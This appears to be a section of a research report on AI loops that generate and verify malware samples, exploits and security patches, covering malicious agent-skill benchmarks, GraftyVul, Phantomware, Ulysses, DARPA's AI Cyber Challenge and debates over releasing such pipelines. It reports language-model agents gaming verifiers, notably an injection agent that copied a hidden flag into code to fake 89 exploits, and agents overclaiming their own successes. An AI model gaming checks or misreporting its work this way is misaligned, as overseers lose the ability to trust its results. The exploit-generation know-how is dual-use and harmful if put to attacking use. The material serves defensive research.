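Malware delivery makes up 87% of the collected skills, which is why VirusTotal scores 88% on them. If malware delivery made up half, and VirusTotal's recall for each behaviour stayed the same, its overall recall would drop to about 57%. The generated set gives roughly equal weight to 108 categories, a mix that no real group of attackers is likely to produce.

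The collected set is therefore the better guide to campaigns like the recent ones. But once a registry has removed those skills and blocked their publishers, attackers have a reason to change methods, and the generated set becomes more informative. Recall for each behaviour is more useful than total recall on either set, because a defender can reweight the behaviours as attacks change.

Constructed samples are especially useful for exposing a detector's blind spots. Chen and colleagues made 266 malicious skills of 16 types, most of them by inserting attacks into real skills. Their scanner, which reads skills without running them, flagged 26 of the 28 that steal data but none of the 11 that destroy files, because those used the same commands as ordinary clean-up scripts. Eleven samples are few, but a scanner that caught a quarter of such attacks would miss all eleven only 4% of the time. When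 Chen and colleagues scanned the instruction files of 138,133 real skills, most of the top-scoring ones were legitimate security tools. They warn that attacks by determined attackers may be better disguised than these samples.

Test sets can be just as misleading about false alarms. Zhao and colleagues tested their own scanner on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. It flagged between 12% and 29% of the benign ones, depending on the language model behind it, and on average 80% of the skills it flagged were malicious. On ClawHub, it flagged only 3.7% of all skills, and the researchers confirmed a quarter of those as malicious. The test predicted neither figure because malicious skills were far more common in it than on ClawHub and its benign skills were apparently harder to judge than typical ones.

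The benign labels can also be weak. Guo and colleagues treated popular skills as benign if they had passed the registry's screening. Wang and colleagues left skills out of their main benign set if the only evidence that they were benign was that a marketplace or scanner had not flagged them, and they took none from MalSkillBench.

Rankings also depend on the underlying language model. On one collected dataset, Yang and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.16 for Tencent's detector with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6.

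### Moving real vulnerabilities into working programs

GraftyVul, which Ram and colleagues presented in August 2026, generates vulnerable programs instead of malware. Nullify, a security company, supplied real vulnerabilities it had found by scanning its clients' software. The system recreates each one in a small host program that already works and has its own tests. The five host programs are in Python, TypeScript, Java, Go and C#.

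A setup script first hides a flag in the host program. The flag is a secret string that nobody can reach through normal use, so an exploit has to read or change it to count as working. Five language-model agents then share the work:

1. A context agent traces how untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation in the original software.
2. A planning agent designs a comparable feature for the host program. It also writes acceptance criteria, which it withholds from the injection agent.
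3. The injection agent adds the vulnerable feature. It can submit its code only if the host program's regression tests pass, which shows that the tested features still work.
4. An exploit agent writes an exploit that must fail on the original host program and succeed on the altered one.
5. A review agent checks that the exploit uses the new vulnerability, that the code meets the criteria and that the flaw resembles the original.

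If the exploit or the review fails, the agents receive feedback and try again. A run ends after three rejections, or earlier if the planning agent or exploit agent gives up. In one successful run, the original flaw was that a service for creating database accounts inserted the caller's password directly into a database command. GraftyVul recreated this flaw in a web application that sets up accounts for new customers.

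Of 1,361 completed runs, 301 (22%) produced an accepted sample. People inspected all 301 and found that 89 were fakes. In these, the injection agent had found the flag in the running environment and copied it into the new feature, where the exploit could retrieve it. The fakes passed the differential check because the altered program revealed the flag and the original did not. The review agent should have caught them but accepted all 89.

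Only 70% of the accepted samples were therefore genuine, and more runs with the same verifier would not have raised that share. Replacing the flag after the injection agent finishes might be a simple fix, because a copied flag would no longer match.

Ram and colleagues also tested the verifier on six of the source vulnerabilities by telling the injection agent to cheat in four ways. Runs with these six succeeded 84% of the time without such instructions.

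| Instruction to the injection agent | Accepted | Accepted and invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the plan and add any simple flaw | 17% | 8.5% |
| Add a different type of flaw | 39% | 11.1% |
| Make cosmetic changes without adding a flaw | 11% | 0% |
| Add an obviously contrived flaw | 44% | 33.3% |

The two columns differ because the verifier's feedback sometimes led the agent to produce a genuine vulnerability after all. The rates are rough because there were only six source vulnerabilities. Still, the verifier was clearly worst at rejecting contrived flaws, and the copied flags were flaws of that kind. A working exploit does not show that a developer might plausibly have written the flaw.

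The 212 genuine samples cover 23 of the 35 categories of weakness that the researchers attempted. Runs cost $2.69 on average, or about $17 per genuine sample, excluding human inspection. Failed runs cost more than successful ones ($3.16 against $1.98), so detecting hopeless cases earlier would save money.

The collection is fairly varied, with a Vendi score of 102 on samples of up to 135 items per dataset. The median in a comparison with 13 other datasets was 109.2. Among collections of reproducible exploits, only ARVO scored higher. But the host programs are demonstration or reference applications, so the code around the flaws is simpler than it was in the originals. The check also favours flaws that let someone read or change hidden data.

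Three people tried to match 42 of the samples to ten original vulnerabilities, to test whether the samples resembled their sources. They chose correctly 59.5% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and agreed with one another only moderately. The audit was too small to assess the whole dataset, and it did not test whether the samples were realistic. But it led the researchers to discover the copied flags.

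### Training on points instead of programs

In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) argues that working malware is a resource-intensive and unreliable source of training data. Someone has to run each variant to confirm that it still does harm. Many methods also keep altering a sample until a particular detector misses it, so they need a well-trained detector to begin with and may never succeed.

Rullo also makes the last point formally. Let V(m) be the set of all working variants of a malware sample m, and let D(x) be 1 if the detector flags x and 0 if it doesn't. The variants that escape detection are

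E(m, D) = {m′ ∈ V(m) : D(m′) = 0}

If the detector flags every working variant, no search can succeed. Even if it misses some, finding one may take arbitrarily long, so no fixed search budget guarantees a result.

The argument is sound, but it does not show how often such searches fail in practice, and it applies only to methods that require evasion. MalSkillBench's loop accepts an attack whether or not a detector would flag it, and it filled every category. Older results suggest that generating working malware was unreliable. Saha and Shukla describe a 2024 study in which only 211 of 400 malware variants written by GPT-3.5 Turbo compiled. MalSkillBench's 85.6% yield came from a much newer model and a simpler format, so generation is probably more reliable now, at least for skills.

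Rullo's alternative is to create training data inside the detector. The experiments use MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's bytes and converts them into 128 numbers, or a point in a 128-dimensional space. Its final layer then decides whether that point is malicious. When a new malware family appears and only a few samples exist, Phantomware makes additional points as follows:

1. Select benign points close to the new family's samples, along with others at the outer edges of the benign group.
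2. For each dimension i, subtract the average of the selected benign points from the malware average to get dᵢ.
3. Divide the size of this difference by the combined spread of the two groups: Fᵢ = |dᵢ| / (σ_M,i + σ_G,i), where the two terms are the standard deviations of the malware and the benign points. A high value means that dimension i separates the groups well.
4. Weight each difference by its relative importance: Δᵢ = dᵢ × Fᵢ / max F.
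5. Move a selected benign point g to g + αΔ, where α is a random number between 0.1 and 1, and label the result malicious.

Suppose there are two dimensions, with differences of 4 and 2 and combined spreads of 2 and 4. Then F is 2 in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second, the weights are 1 and 0.25, and Δ = (4, 0.5). With α = 0.5, the benign point (1, 1) moves to (3, 1.25).

Phantomware then retrains only MalConv's final layer, using these points and a selection of real programs. The new points don't correspond to actual programs, so nobody has to write or run any malware.

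Rullo tested this on 57 families of Windows malware. For each one, MalConv trained on five samples from that family plus all the other families, and was then tested on the family's ten most recent samples. It detected 510 of the 570 test samples (89%). With 50 artificial points per family, it detected 558 (98%). All the original misses were in 23 families, where detection rose from 74% to about 95%.

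Retraining also raised the share of benign programs that MalConv flagged, from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. On a network with 100,000 harmless programs, that could mean up to 8,000 false alarms. Some increase was likely, because a point with α = 0.1 can be almost identical to a benign program and still have a malicious label. Lowering MalConv's threshold would also have caught more malware and raised more false alarms. Without a comparison with that simpler change, it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the points well.

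### Comparison with adversarial training

In adversarial training, a detector learns from altered samples that previously fooled it. Rullo applied 11 published alteration methods to the same five samples from each family and retrained MalConv's final layer on the altered samples. The retrained model performed about as well as Phantomware in all but five families, where it did worse, and its false alarm rate exceeded 10% for three families.

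Phantomware's clearer advantages are speed and predictability. Creating its points took about six minutes per family, whereas the 11 alteration methods took 655 minutes in total. The number of successful alterations ranged from 2 for one family to 155 for another. Rullo did not check whether the altered programs still worked. Checking would have added time and left fewer samples.

Variety mattered more than quantity. MalConv originally caught one of ten test samples from the Vflooder family. Training on five altered programs from one method raised this to ten, while 49 from another raised it only to four. 500 Phantomware points also worked no better than 50. These results support using some form of novelty check when training a detector, although a difference in source code may not produce a useful difference inside the detector.

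The comparison doesn't show whether a loop would produce better training data, because all 11 methods make limited changes to existing files, whereas a language model can write a new program with the same purpose.

Artificial points exist only in one detector's internal space, so they cannot test a scanner that reads source code or a sandbox that runs programs. Researchers also cannot run a point to check whether its malicious label is right. Because Phantomware leaves the earlier layers unchanged, retraining cannot separate a malicious program from a harmless one if those layers turn both into the same 128 numbers. Artificial points may therefore be an easy way to adjust an existing detector, but measuring how well different detectors work still requires actual samples.

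### Do generated programs improve detectors?

Some evidence suggests that training on altered programs helps. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector for malicious Python packages that was trained on packages whose code had been altered without changing its behaviour. This training made the detector 2.5 times more robust to such changes. On real packages, it found six more with deliberately obscured code than the original detector, an increase of 10%. Automatic code transformations, not a language model, produced the altered packages.

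Rullo tested Phantomware on later malware, but its training points were not programs. The missing experiment would train a detector on programs written by a language model and test it on real malware that appeared afterwards. It would also need to compare detectors at the same false-alarm rate and include one trained on unverified programs, to find out whether the loop's checks are worth running.

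The test data should come from new sources as well as a later date. *The Devil Wears Markdown* tuned its detector on 560 skills and tested it on 140 others, but both groups came from the same sources, including MalSkillBench. Although it kept exact copies on the same side of the split, a detector could still do well on such a test by recognising one generator's style. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, unfamiliar sources reduced detection performance far more than unfamiliar structures did.

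Datasets can also improve a detector without retraining it. Yang and colleagues studied the errors of six detectors on collected and constructed skills. False alarms often occurred because a detector flagged a sensitive operation, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needed it. In some missed attacks, a detector had detected the malicious behaviour but rated it too minor to block.

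Yang and colleagues used these findings to rewrite the prompts of skill-vetter, a detector based on a language model. They tested it on held-out samples and an additional dataset. Its average F1 score rose in eight of nine settings, by as much as 22.7 percentage points.

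## Confirming vulnerabilities and repairing code

Security teams also use the loop on flaws in ordinary software. A generator can write an exploit to test whether a suspected vulnerability is real, or a patch, which changes the code to remove the flaw. Confirming a flaw is easier to automate than repairing it, because one successful attack proves that the flaw exists, but patched code may still have the flaw however many attacks fail.

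### Why a working exploit is strong evidence

Maintainers receive more vulnerability reports than they can check. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar et al., 2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, whose developers stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of plausible but mostly poor AI-written reports. In May 2026, GitHub published a record 1,560 reviewed advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities. *ULYSSES* estimates from a sample that about half of them had no working exploit.

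Unlike a scanner's warning, a working exploit shows that an attacker's input can reach the faulty code, get past any checks on the way and cause harm. Maintainers can also rerun the exploit after a repair to check whether it still works.

### From suspicion to repair

| Step | What success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner, model or person suspects a flaw | The code deserves a closer look | Whether an attacker can reach the flaw |
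| An exploit works in a sandbox | An attack causes harm in that environment | Other routes to the flaw, or a different flaw behind the same effect |
| The patched program builds | The new code is well formed | Almost everything about its behaviour |
| The exploit no longer works | The patch stops this attack | Variants of the attack, or a broken test that looks like a successful repair |
| Regression tests pass | The tested features still work | Features without tests |

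*PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch that passes the last three steps "plausible" and stresses that it may still be wrong. For example, deleting an important function can stop an attack without fixing the underlying flaw. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can stop every repeat of the known attack while the flaw remains reachable by another path.

### Ulysses and its planted secrets

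Oke and colleagues' system, Ulysses, attacks test copies of web applications. A planning agent reads the source code and proposes several possible attacks. Other agents try them in parallel, and a reflection agent summarises the results for the next round. The rounds continue until the system reaches a limit on time or attempts.

A separate program checks whether an attack worked. It plants random secrets in the application and looks for eight kinds of effect, such as unauthorised access to a file or a change to a database record. The agents run on a different machine and never see the planted values, so they cannot fake a success by printing the right message, as was possible with CVE2PoC.

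The independent check made a large difference. When agents judged their own attacks on a set of synthetic web flaws, only 42% of the successes they claimed were real. For a simpler agent with the same tools, the figure was 19%.

The main test used 25 real applications with vulnerabilities published after the models' training data ended. Ulysses produced verified exploits for 10 of them when given the basic facts from an advisory (the type of weakness, the affected component and the expected effect), but only four without the advisory, so finding the flaw was a bigger obstacle than exploiting it. In one application, the agent found the faulty code but was misled by a protective check that the program used elsewhere, and it never established that an attacker could reach the flaw. It succeeded when given a static analyser's findings.

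Four of the ten exploits were the first for their advisories, though the flaws themselves were already public. Ulysses succeeded on 4 of the 11 advisories that had no public exploit and 6 of the 14 that had one. These similar rates suggest that it was not relying on published exploits.

The effect check doesn't identify which flaw caused an effect, so when Ulysses had an advisory or a scanner's findings, Oke and colleagues also required the successful request to match the published vulnerability. The eight effects exclude memory errors and attacks that only make a service unavailable. They ran each application once per condition because repeated deployments were slow and expensive, so the success rates are rough. They don't report a cost in dollars.

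### Reproducing published vulnerabilities

An earlier pipeline had a higher success rate on a different mix of software. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) reproduced 71 of 102 vulnerabilities published between 2020 and 2025. Its best model was GPT-4o, which is now far less capable than the best current models.

The pipeline reads a vulnerability's public description and any linked pages, then lists the conditions an attack needs and the effects it should have, such as a crash. The model uses this list to build an isolated environment and write the exploit. The pipeline returns compiler and runtime errors to the model until the code runs, then tests whether the expected effects occurred. Cases needed between one and ten iterations.

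The 70% success rate includes cases in which a person stepped in after the automatic attempts ran out. For some effects, such as heavy memory use, people also checked the result by hand. At least 15 of the 71 successes involved the machine-learning library TensorFlow, so the rate may not apply to a broader mix of software.

The success test is also less independent than the one in Ulysses. The same model derives the exploit and the expected effects from the same description, so a misunderstanding could affect both. Lotfi and colleagues found significant inconsistencies in the published descriptions, which makes such misunderstandings more likely.

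Reproducing a vulnerability is most useful if a maintainer can understand the resulting exploit. In an evaluation by Liu and colleagues, people rated CVE2PoC's exploits 4.15 out of 5 for readability, compared with 3.62 for human-written exploits.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

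According to *SoK*, a study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a patch earned three to six points and an exploit only one or two. The organisers tested each patch against all the teams' exploits, so a team couldn't rely on a patch that blocked only its own exploit.

| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 54 of 63 (86%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws, by DARPA's count | 18 | 11 |
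| Real flaws, by Zhang and colleagues' count | 25 | 12 |

The first two rows come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per successful task. A task could be an exploit, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a set of linked findings, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. The total works out to about $6,600 for each distinct flaw patched, planted or real. This figure is higher partly because seven teams worked on the same software.

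Patch accuracy varied widely. The winner, Team Atlanta, reached 84%, while two other teams reached 32% and 23%. One of these two, Theori, lost second place because of penalties for inaccurate submissions. Shellphish reached 100%, but it filtered its patches strictly and patched a different mix of flaws. Its checks included five minutes of fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes.

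After the final, DARPA offered the teams further prizes for work on real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to adopt the systems, and Theori had agreements with fewer than five of these operators.

### CodeMender and accepted patches

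Acceptance by a project's own maintainers is a stronger sign of a patch's quality than a competition score. In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its repair agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, including some projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number of patches that maintainers rejected.

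CodeMender's checks include static analysis, fuzzing, comparison of program versions, logical solvers and a language model that criticises the proposed change, according to Particle News' *DeepMind introduces CodeMender an autonomous agent to fix software vulnerabilities*. Human researchers also reviewed every patch during the pilot, so the 72 fixes are evidence of what the agent and its reviewers can do together.

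Google's *From finding to fixing* describes connecting CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software, so that maintainers receive a proposed patch with the bug report. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google began offering CodeMender as a managed service that confirms flaws by running exploits in the customer's own sandbox. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* says that language-model judges check whether a patch preserves existing functions, and that developers approve each change.

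Newer models are also much more capable. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a score of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a vulnerability benchmark. But a high benchmark score doesn't show how many of a model's patches a maintainer would accept.

### Plausible patches that are wrong

Early repair models often changed the wrong part of the code, and *VulnRepairEval* (2025) attributed most failures to this error. On *PATCHEVAL* (2025), the best system's patches passed security and functional tests for 53 of 230 vulnerabilities (23%). As models improve, more of their patches pass such tests, so the number of passing patches that are wrong matters more.

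Zhang and colleagues measured this by giving two simple agents the exploits for the 63 planted flaws in DARPA's final. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. Automatic checks covered the build, the exploit and the functional tests, and two people then reviewed the patches independently.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Flaws with a patch that also passed review |
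|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 |
| A simple repair agent | 57 | 31 |

No patch passed the review for 38% of the flaws that Claude Code seemed to have fixed, and for 46% of those that the other agent seemed to have fixed. Some patches stopped a crash without fixing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Others fixed only the place named in the error report, or introduced a new fault such as a memory leak. One patch to an image library prevented the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images.

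A good test can catch some of these mistakes automatically. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 bugs for which the original developers had added a test along with their fix. These tests, which the agents never saw, check whether the patched program behaves as its developers intended on inputs related to the bug.

| Model | Blocked the exploit | Passed existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
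|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of Opus 4.7's patches that blocked the exploit failed the developers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests caught little of this problem.

One of the bugs affected range(), a function in the programming language PHP that makes a list of values between two endpoints. Certain combinations of input types caused it to crash. One possible patch rejects any mixture of types at the point where the crash occurs. It blocks the exploit and passes all the existing tests. But PHP deliberately allows a number to be combined with a numeral written as text, such as 9.9 with "0", so the patch breaks valid programs. It fails the developers' new test, which includes this case.

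Showing an agent the exploit mainly helps it block that exploit. For each of 62 bugs in Go, another programming language, Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 a readable program that triggered the bug. This raised the number of patches that stopped the exploit from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests only from 26 to 30. The exploit is therefore useful for guiding a repair, but a poor test of the patch once the agent has seen it.

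Like other hidden tests, developers' tests can reject good patches. Le and colleagues found one cause that affected up to about 32% of cases in one run. Agents sometimes edited the same test file as the developers, so the benchmark could not install the new test and recorded a correct patch as a failure. Restoring the original test files before installing the new test solved this.

### Attacking each new patch

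*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding check that attacks the patched program. An exploit agent confirms the flaw, and a patching agent repairs it. The exploit agent then looks for another way to exploit the same flaw. If it succeeds, the new exploit joins the list of attacks that the patch must block. This is the counterexample-guided method from the start of the report, except that a limited search by an agent replaces the solver.

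Each exploit has three possible outcomes: "reproduced", "blocked" and "inconclusive". A timeout or a failed build counts as inconclusive, so the patching agent gets no credit for breaking the test. The system also prevents the exploit agent from weakening the program and the patching agent from changing the exploits.

In 41% of runs on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java software, the exploit agent got past a patch that had blocked the first exploit. Some of these exploits may be only minor variations on earlier ones, because the system did not check how different they were. The success rate did not fall in later rounds, and in four runs the agent was still finding new exploits when it reached the four-round limit. A patch may therefore still have gaps even if a search finds no more exploits.

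Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote separate exploits, which neither agent saw, to test the final patches fairly. They compared the full loop with a single repair attempt made without an exploit, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both.

| | Single repair | Repair with repeated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen exploits blocked, where the official fix also blocks them | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Unseen exploits blocked, where the official fix does not | 42.1% | 62.5% |
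| Vulnerabilities with every exploit of the first kind blocked | 65 of 101 | 76 of 101 |
| Average cost per vulnerability | $0.45 | $2.09 |

(The first two rows are averages across vulnerabilities, with zero for any that a method failed to repair.)

The full loop cost $165 more in total, or about $15 for each additional vulnerability in the third row. This is cheap, but 25 vulnerabilities still lacked full coverage. Most of the gain came from the repeated attacks. Giving the patching agent only the first exploit had no statistically detectable benefit, and in one case it led the agent to repair a single route where the simpler method had repaired several.

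Patches from other systems can do much worse on the same test. LoopRepair, which checks its patches against a single crashing input, reported patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. Its patches blocked all the unseen exploits of the first kind for only 10 of the 39 vulnerabilities that Iranmanesh and colleagues could score.

Developers' official fixes also have gaps. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the researchers found exploits that still worked after the fix. In 2016, for example, the developers of plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives, added a check to keep unpacked files inside the intended folder. The check compared only the opening characters of the file path, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name started the same way. The developers corrected this in 2025 by making the check compare whole folder names.

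Human review was still important after all these automatic checks. Reviewers looked for problems such as unintended changes in function and weakened security checks. They rejected 26 of the 92 patches they received (28%) when the model was GPT-5.6 Luna, but only one when it was Claude Haiku 4.5.

Fuzzing can also search for unintended changes by running the old and new programs on the same generated inputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of vulnerability repair, lists several systems that do this. The patch has to change what happens during an attack, so someone still has to decide which differences are faults.

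### One success against every input

The difference between the two tasks is easy to state formally. Let P be the original program and P′ the patched one. An exploit has to show that

∃x: P(x) causes the harm

so a single input x is enough. A correct patch has to satisfy

∀x: P′(x) does not cause the harm, and ∀x ∈ L: P′(x) = R(x)

where L is the set of legitimate inputs and R(x) is the required result. The first condition removes the flaw, and the second preserves the program's function. A patch that makes the program reject everything meets only the first. The image library's patch, which spoiled the colours, stopped the crash but failed the second.

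Random testing is a weak defence against an attacker who is searching for inputs that still trigger a flaw. If one input in 2³² does, a million random tests have about a 99.98% chance of missing it. An attacker who understands the code can target that input directly.

Verifying an exploit and verifying a patch take different amounts of work for the same reason. With an independent check like the one in Ulysses, most of the work of confirming a flaw is searching for an exploit, and checking a successful one takes a single run. For a patch, checking may take more work than the search. Zhang and colleagues spent $341 on model use for their two simple agents, but reviewing the patches took two person-weeks. At an assumed $50 an hour for 80 hours, the review would have cost $4,000, almost 12 times as much.

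Generating more patches does not remove the need for this work. Judged by the developers' tests, about 67% of Opus 4.7's exploit-blocking patches were correct. If a loop accepts the first patch that blocks the exploit, and its attempts resemble those in the study, at most about 67% of the patches it accepts will be correct. If each additional check caught half the remaining wrong patches and rejected no correct ones, that share would rise to about 80% after one check, 89% after two and 94% after three. Each check helps less than the one before, and the gains would probably be smaller in practice because real checks often miss the same mistakes.

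### Where proof and memory safety help

Formal proof, which covers every input, is most practical for properties that do not depend on a program's purpose, such as never reading past the end of an array. A developer can state such a property once and have a machine recheck it after every patch, although the proof may need updating. Anthropic's proofs for 123 open-source libraries suggest that such proofs are becoming feasible on a large scale.

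Proving that a patch preserves function is harder, because somebody first has to specify the correct behaviour. The old program is an incomplete guide, since it handles some inputs wrongly. In the PHP example, the patch that wrongly rejects valid inputs would satisfy a specification that only required range() never to crash. The specification would also have to state which mixtures of types the function should allow.

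Memory-safe code also spares developers from having to find every route to an out-of-bounds array access. The language or compiler can add a check that stops the program before it touches memory outside the array. CodeMender added annotations for such checks to parts of libwebp, an image library, and Particle News reports that DeepMind believes they would have blocked a known exploit from 2023. A failed check may still stop the program, so an attacker might be able to make a service unavailable even if they can't take it over.

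Memory safety does not prevent logic errors, such as the faulty folder check in plexus-utils, which is written in Java. Memory errors can also still occur in memory-safe languages, because developers can bypass the protections in marked sections of code. Le and colleagues' collection includes 25 bugs, covering both memory and logic errors, from projects in Rust, a language designed for memory safety. Rewriting an old program in such a language could also break any of its existing behaviour, so it needs much more functional testing than a small patch or a set of annotations.

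## Who gains from the loop, and how access is limited

A generate-verify-refine loop is dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. The specification determines which programs the loop keeps, so the generator, sandbox and search can stay the same for either use. For example, one of MalTool's sandbox tests accepts a program if a test file becomes unreadable. If that test were reversed, the same loop could look for programs that keep the file readable during an attack.

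For exploits, attackers and defenders even share the same specification. A maintainer who wants to confirm a flaw and a criminal who wants to use it both need an input that makes the program misbehave. They differ in whose software they attack and what they do afterwards, and a model can't reliably infer either from the request. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that APT45, a North Korean hacking group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and validate exploits for them. Lotfi and colleagues built their pipeline to do much the same job for defenders.

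### What can spread

Research on such a loop can spread the model, the verifier, the generated samples or the detectors' results.

| What spreads | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Code that the attacker could not write alone | Faster repairs, tests and reviews |
| Verifier | Knowledge of which programs work before using them | A way to confirm reports and remove bad samples |
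| Generated samples | Working examples to copy or adapt | Data for testing and training detectors |
| Detector results | A list of what each scanner misses | The same list, as a guide to what to fix or avoid buying |

A verifier helps most where the generator usually fails. With MalTool's three open models, it raised the average share of working tools by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, but by a factor of 50 for the hardest combination of model and behaviour.

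An attacker without a verifier could try each program on a victim instead. Suppose each attempt works with probability p, and each failure leads to the attacker's discovery with probability d. The chance of success before discovery is then

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose an attacker keeps testing code on the victim's system, and each attempt has a 10% chance of working. The attacker has a 92% chance of succeeding before being noticed if the victim notices 1% of failures, but only an 18% chance if the victim notices half of them. A private verifier lets the attacker fail without being seen, so it helps most against organisations that monitor their systems well.

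### The dispute over publication

The main argument for publishing is that developers cannot fix failures they don't know about. Hu and colleagues argue that documenting the scanners' failures prevents a false sense of security and does more good in the long run than keeping them secret. Two of the scanners they tested did no better than chance, which a customer would struggle to discover alone. Such findings can also lead to better detectors. Yang and colleagues, for example, used the errors of several detectors to improve one.

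An attacker can read the same results and choose a behaviour that the scanners miss. But the scanners in Hu and colleagues' study are publicly available, so attackers could already find out which behaviours they miss. A defender who wants to measure a miss rate first needs a large set of verified malicious samples. Publishing the results therefore probably saves defenders more work than it saves attackers. The case for publishing the samples and the pipeline is weaker, because a scanner's developer could receive them privately.

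Some defences work whether or not attackers know about them. Hu and colleagues suggest security policies that limit what a tool may do while it runs. A tool that cannot open a password file cannot steal its contents, however many variants an attacker generates. Such policies are hard to write, though, because loose ones leave agents exposed and strict ones stop useful tools from working.

The main argument against publishing is that a verifier would let unskilled attackers check whether malicious code from a model works, which they may be unable to do themselves. In October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of patches for two flaws in PHP. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. This suggests that working code is scarce. Defenders also have to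 sort through these supposed exploits, so they need verifiers too.

One reply is that attackers can easily rebuild a simple verifier. Checking whether a file has changed takes little code, and a current coding model could write it. This is a good reply for MalTool's 13 behaviours but a less convincing one for exploits, which have to be tested on a working copy of the vulnerable software. Lotfi and colleagues' pipeline also sometimes needed human help, even though it started from public descriptions.

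The reply also weakens the case for publishing the code, because if attackers can easily rebuild a verifier, defenders can too, and releasing it achieves little. If rebuilding it is hard, keeping the code secret hinders both attackers and defenders. Controlled access can help defenders more than attackers, because an honest researcher can apply for the code, while an attacker has to deceive whoever checks the application.

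### Two release policies

Hu and colleagues published the benign tools from MalTool but restricted access to the malicious samples and the pipeline that made them. Applicants must agree to use the restricted material only for research on detection and mitigation. Hu and colleagues verify each applicant's institutional affiliation and decide case by case.

This policy suits the material because the pipeline can produce more working samples for a few cents each. But the paper still describes the pipeline's design, so the restriction protects only the code and samples. An affiliation check can also exclude competent independent researchers, and it can't stop an approved user from passing the files on.

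Guo and colleagues instead released MalSkillBench's dataset, baselines and evaluation pipeline openly so that researchers could compare detectors fairly. Security companies had published counts of malicious skills but withheld the samples, and the few public academic benchmarks contained only 157. Each detector's developers had tested it on their own private data. They also argue that a benchmark limited to current attacks cannot show which detector is better, which is a reason to release generated samples as well as collected ones.

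Openness has already helped other researchers find mistakes, such as the duplicates and doubtful labels that Yang and colleagues found among the collected skills. Outsiders need permission from MalTool's creators to check its malicious samples.

Releasing MalSkillBench's collected skills gives attackers little, because those skills were already public. The generated skills are riskier because, although they adapt attack patterns from existing collections, they are new packages that someone could upload to a registry. The registry can block exact copies because it has the same files, but altered versions may get through.

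Neither paper measures whether releasing the material changed the number of attacks, so the choice between the policies is a matter of judgement. A sensible compromise would be to publish the results and the collected samples, but restrict the generated samples and the code that makes them. Restriction also has a scientific benefit, because a public test set becomes less informative once developers have trained their detectors on it.

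### Evidence of real use

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers for Google, has documented a shift from experiments with language models to attacks that use them. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, described malware in active operations that could use a language model to change its behaviour while running. The group called this use nascent. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, covered further malware that experimented with calls to a model, and underground services that resell access to commercial models.

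The table shows how far several later examples had progressed and whether their makers appear to have tested the generated code. The first four rows come from the May 2026 report, and the last comes from the November report.

| Example | Stage | Testing of the generated code |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, malware that requests new code from a model | Experiments | None described |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, malware disguised with model-written filler | Attacks on Ukrainian organisations | None described |
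| An exploit for a previously unknown flaw | Planned mass attack, which Google may have prevented | None described |
| APT45's work on known flaws | Apparently preparation | Validation of exploits |
| exploit_agent, which turns patches into exploits | Attacks on real targets | Runs the exploit on a target |

Rewriting or padding code is much easier than running a loop with a verifier. CANFAIL's code contains comments labelling certain blocks as unused, so its makers apparently did not clean up the model's output. The example of the unknown flaw is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Google is highly confident that a model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, but bases this on the script's style, including an invented severity score.

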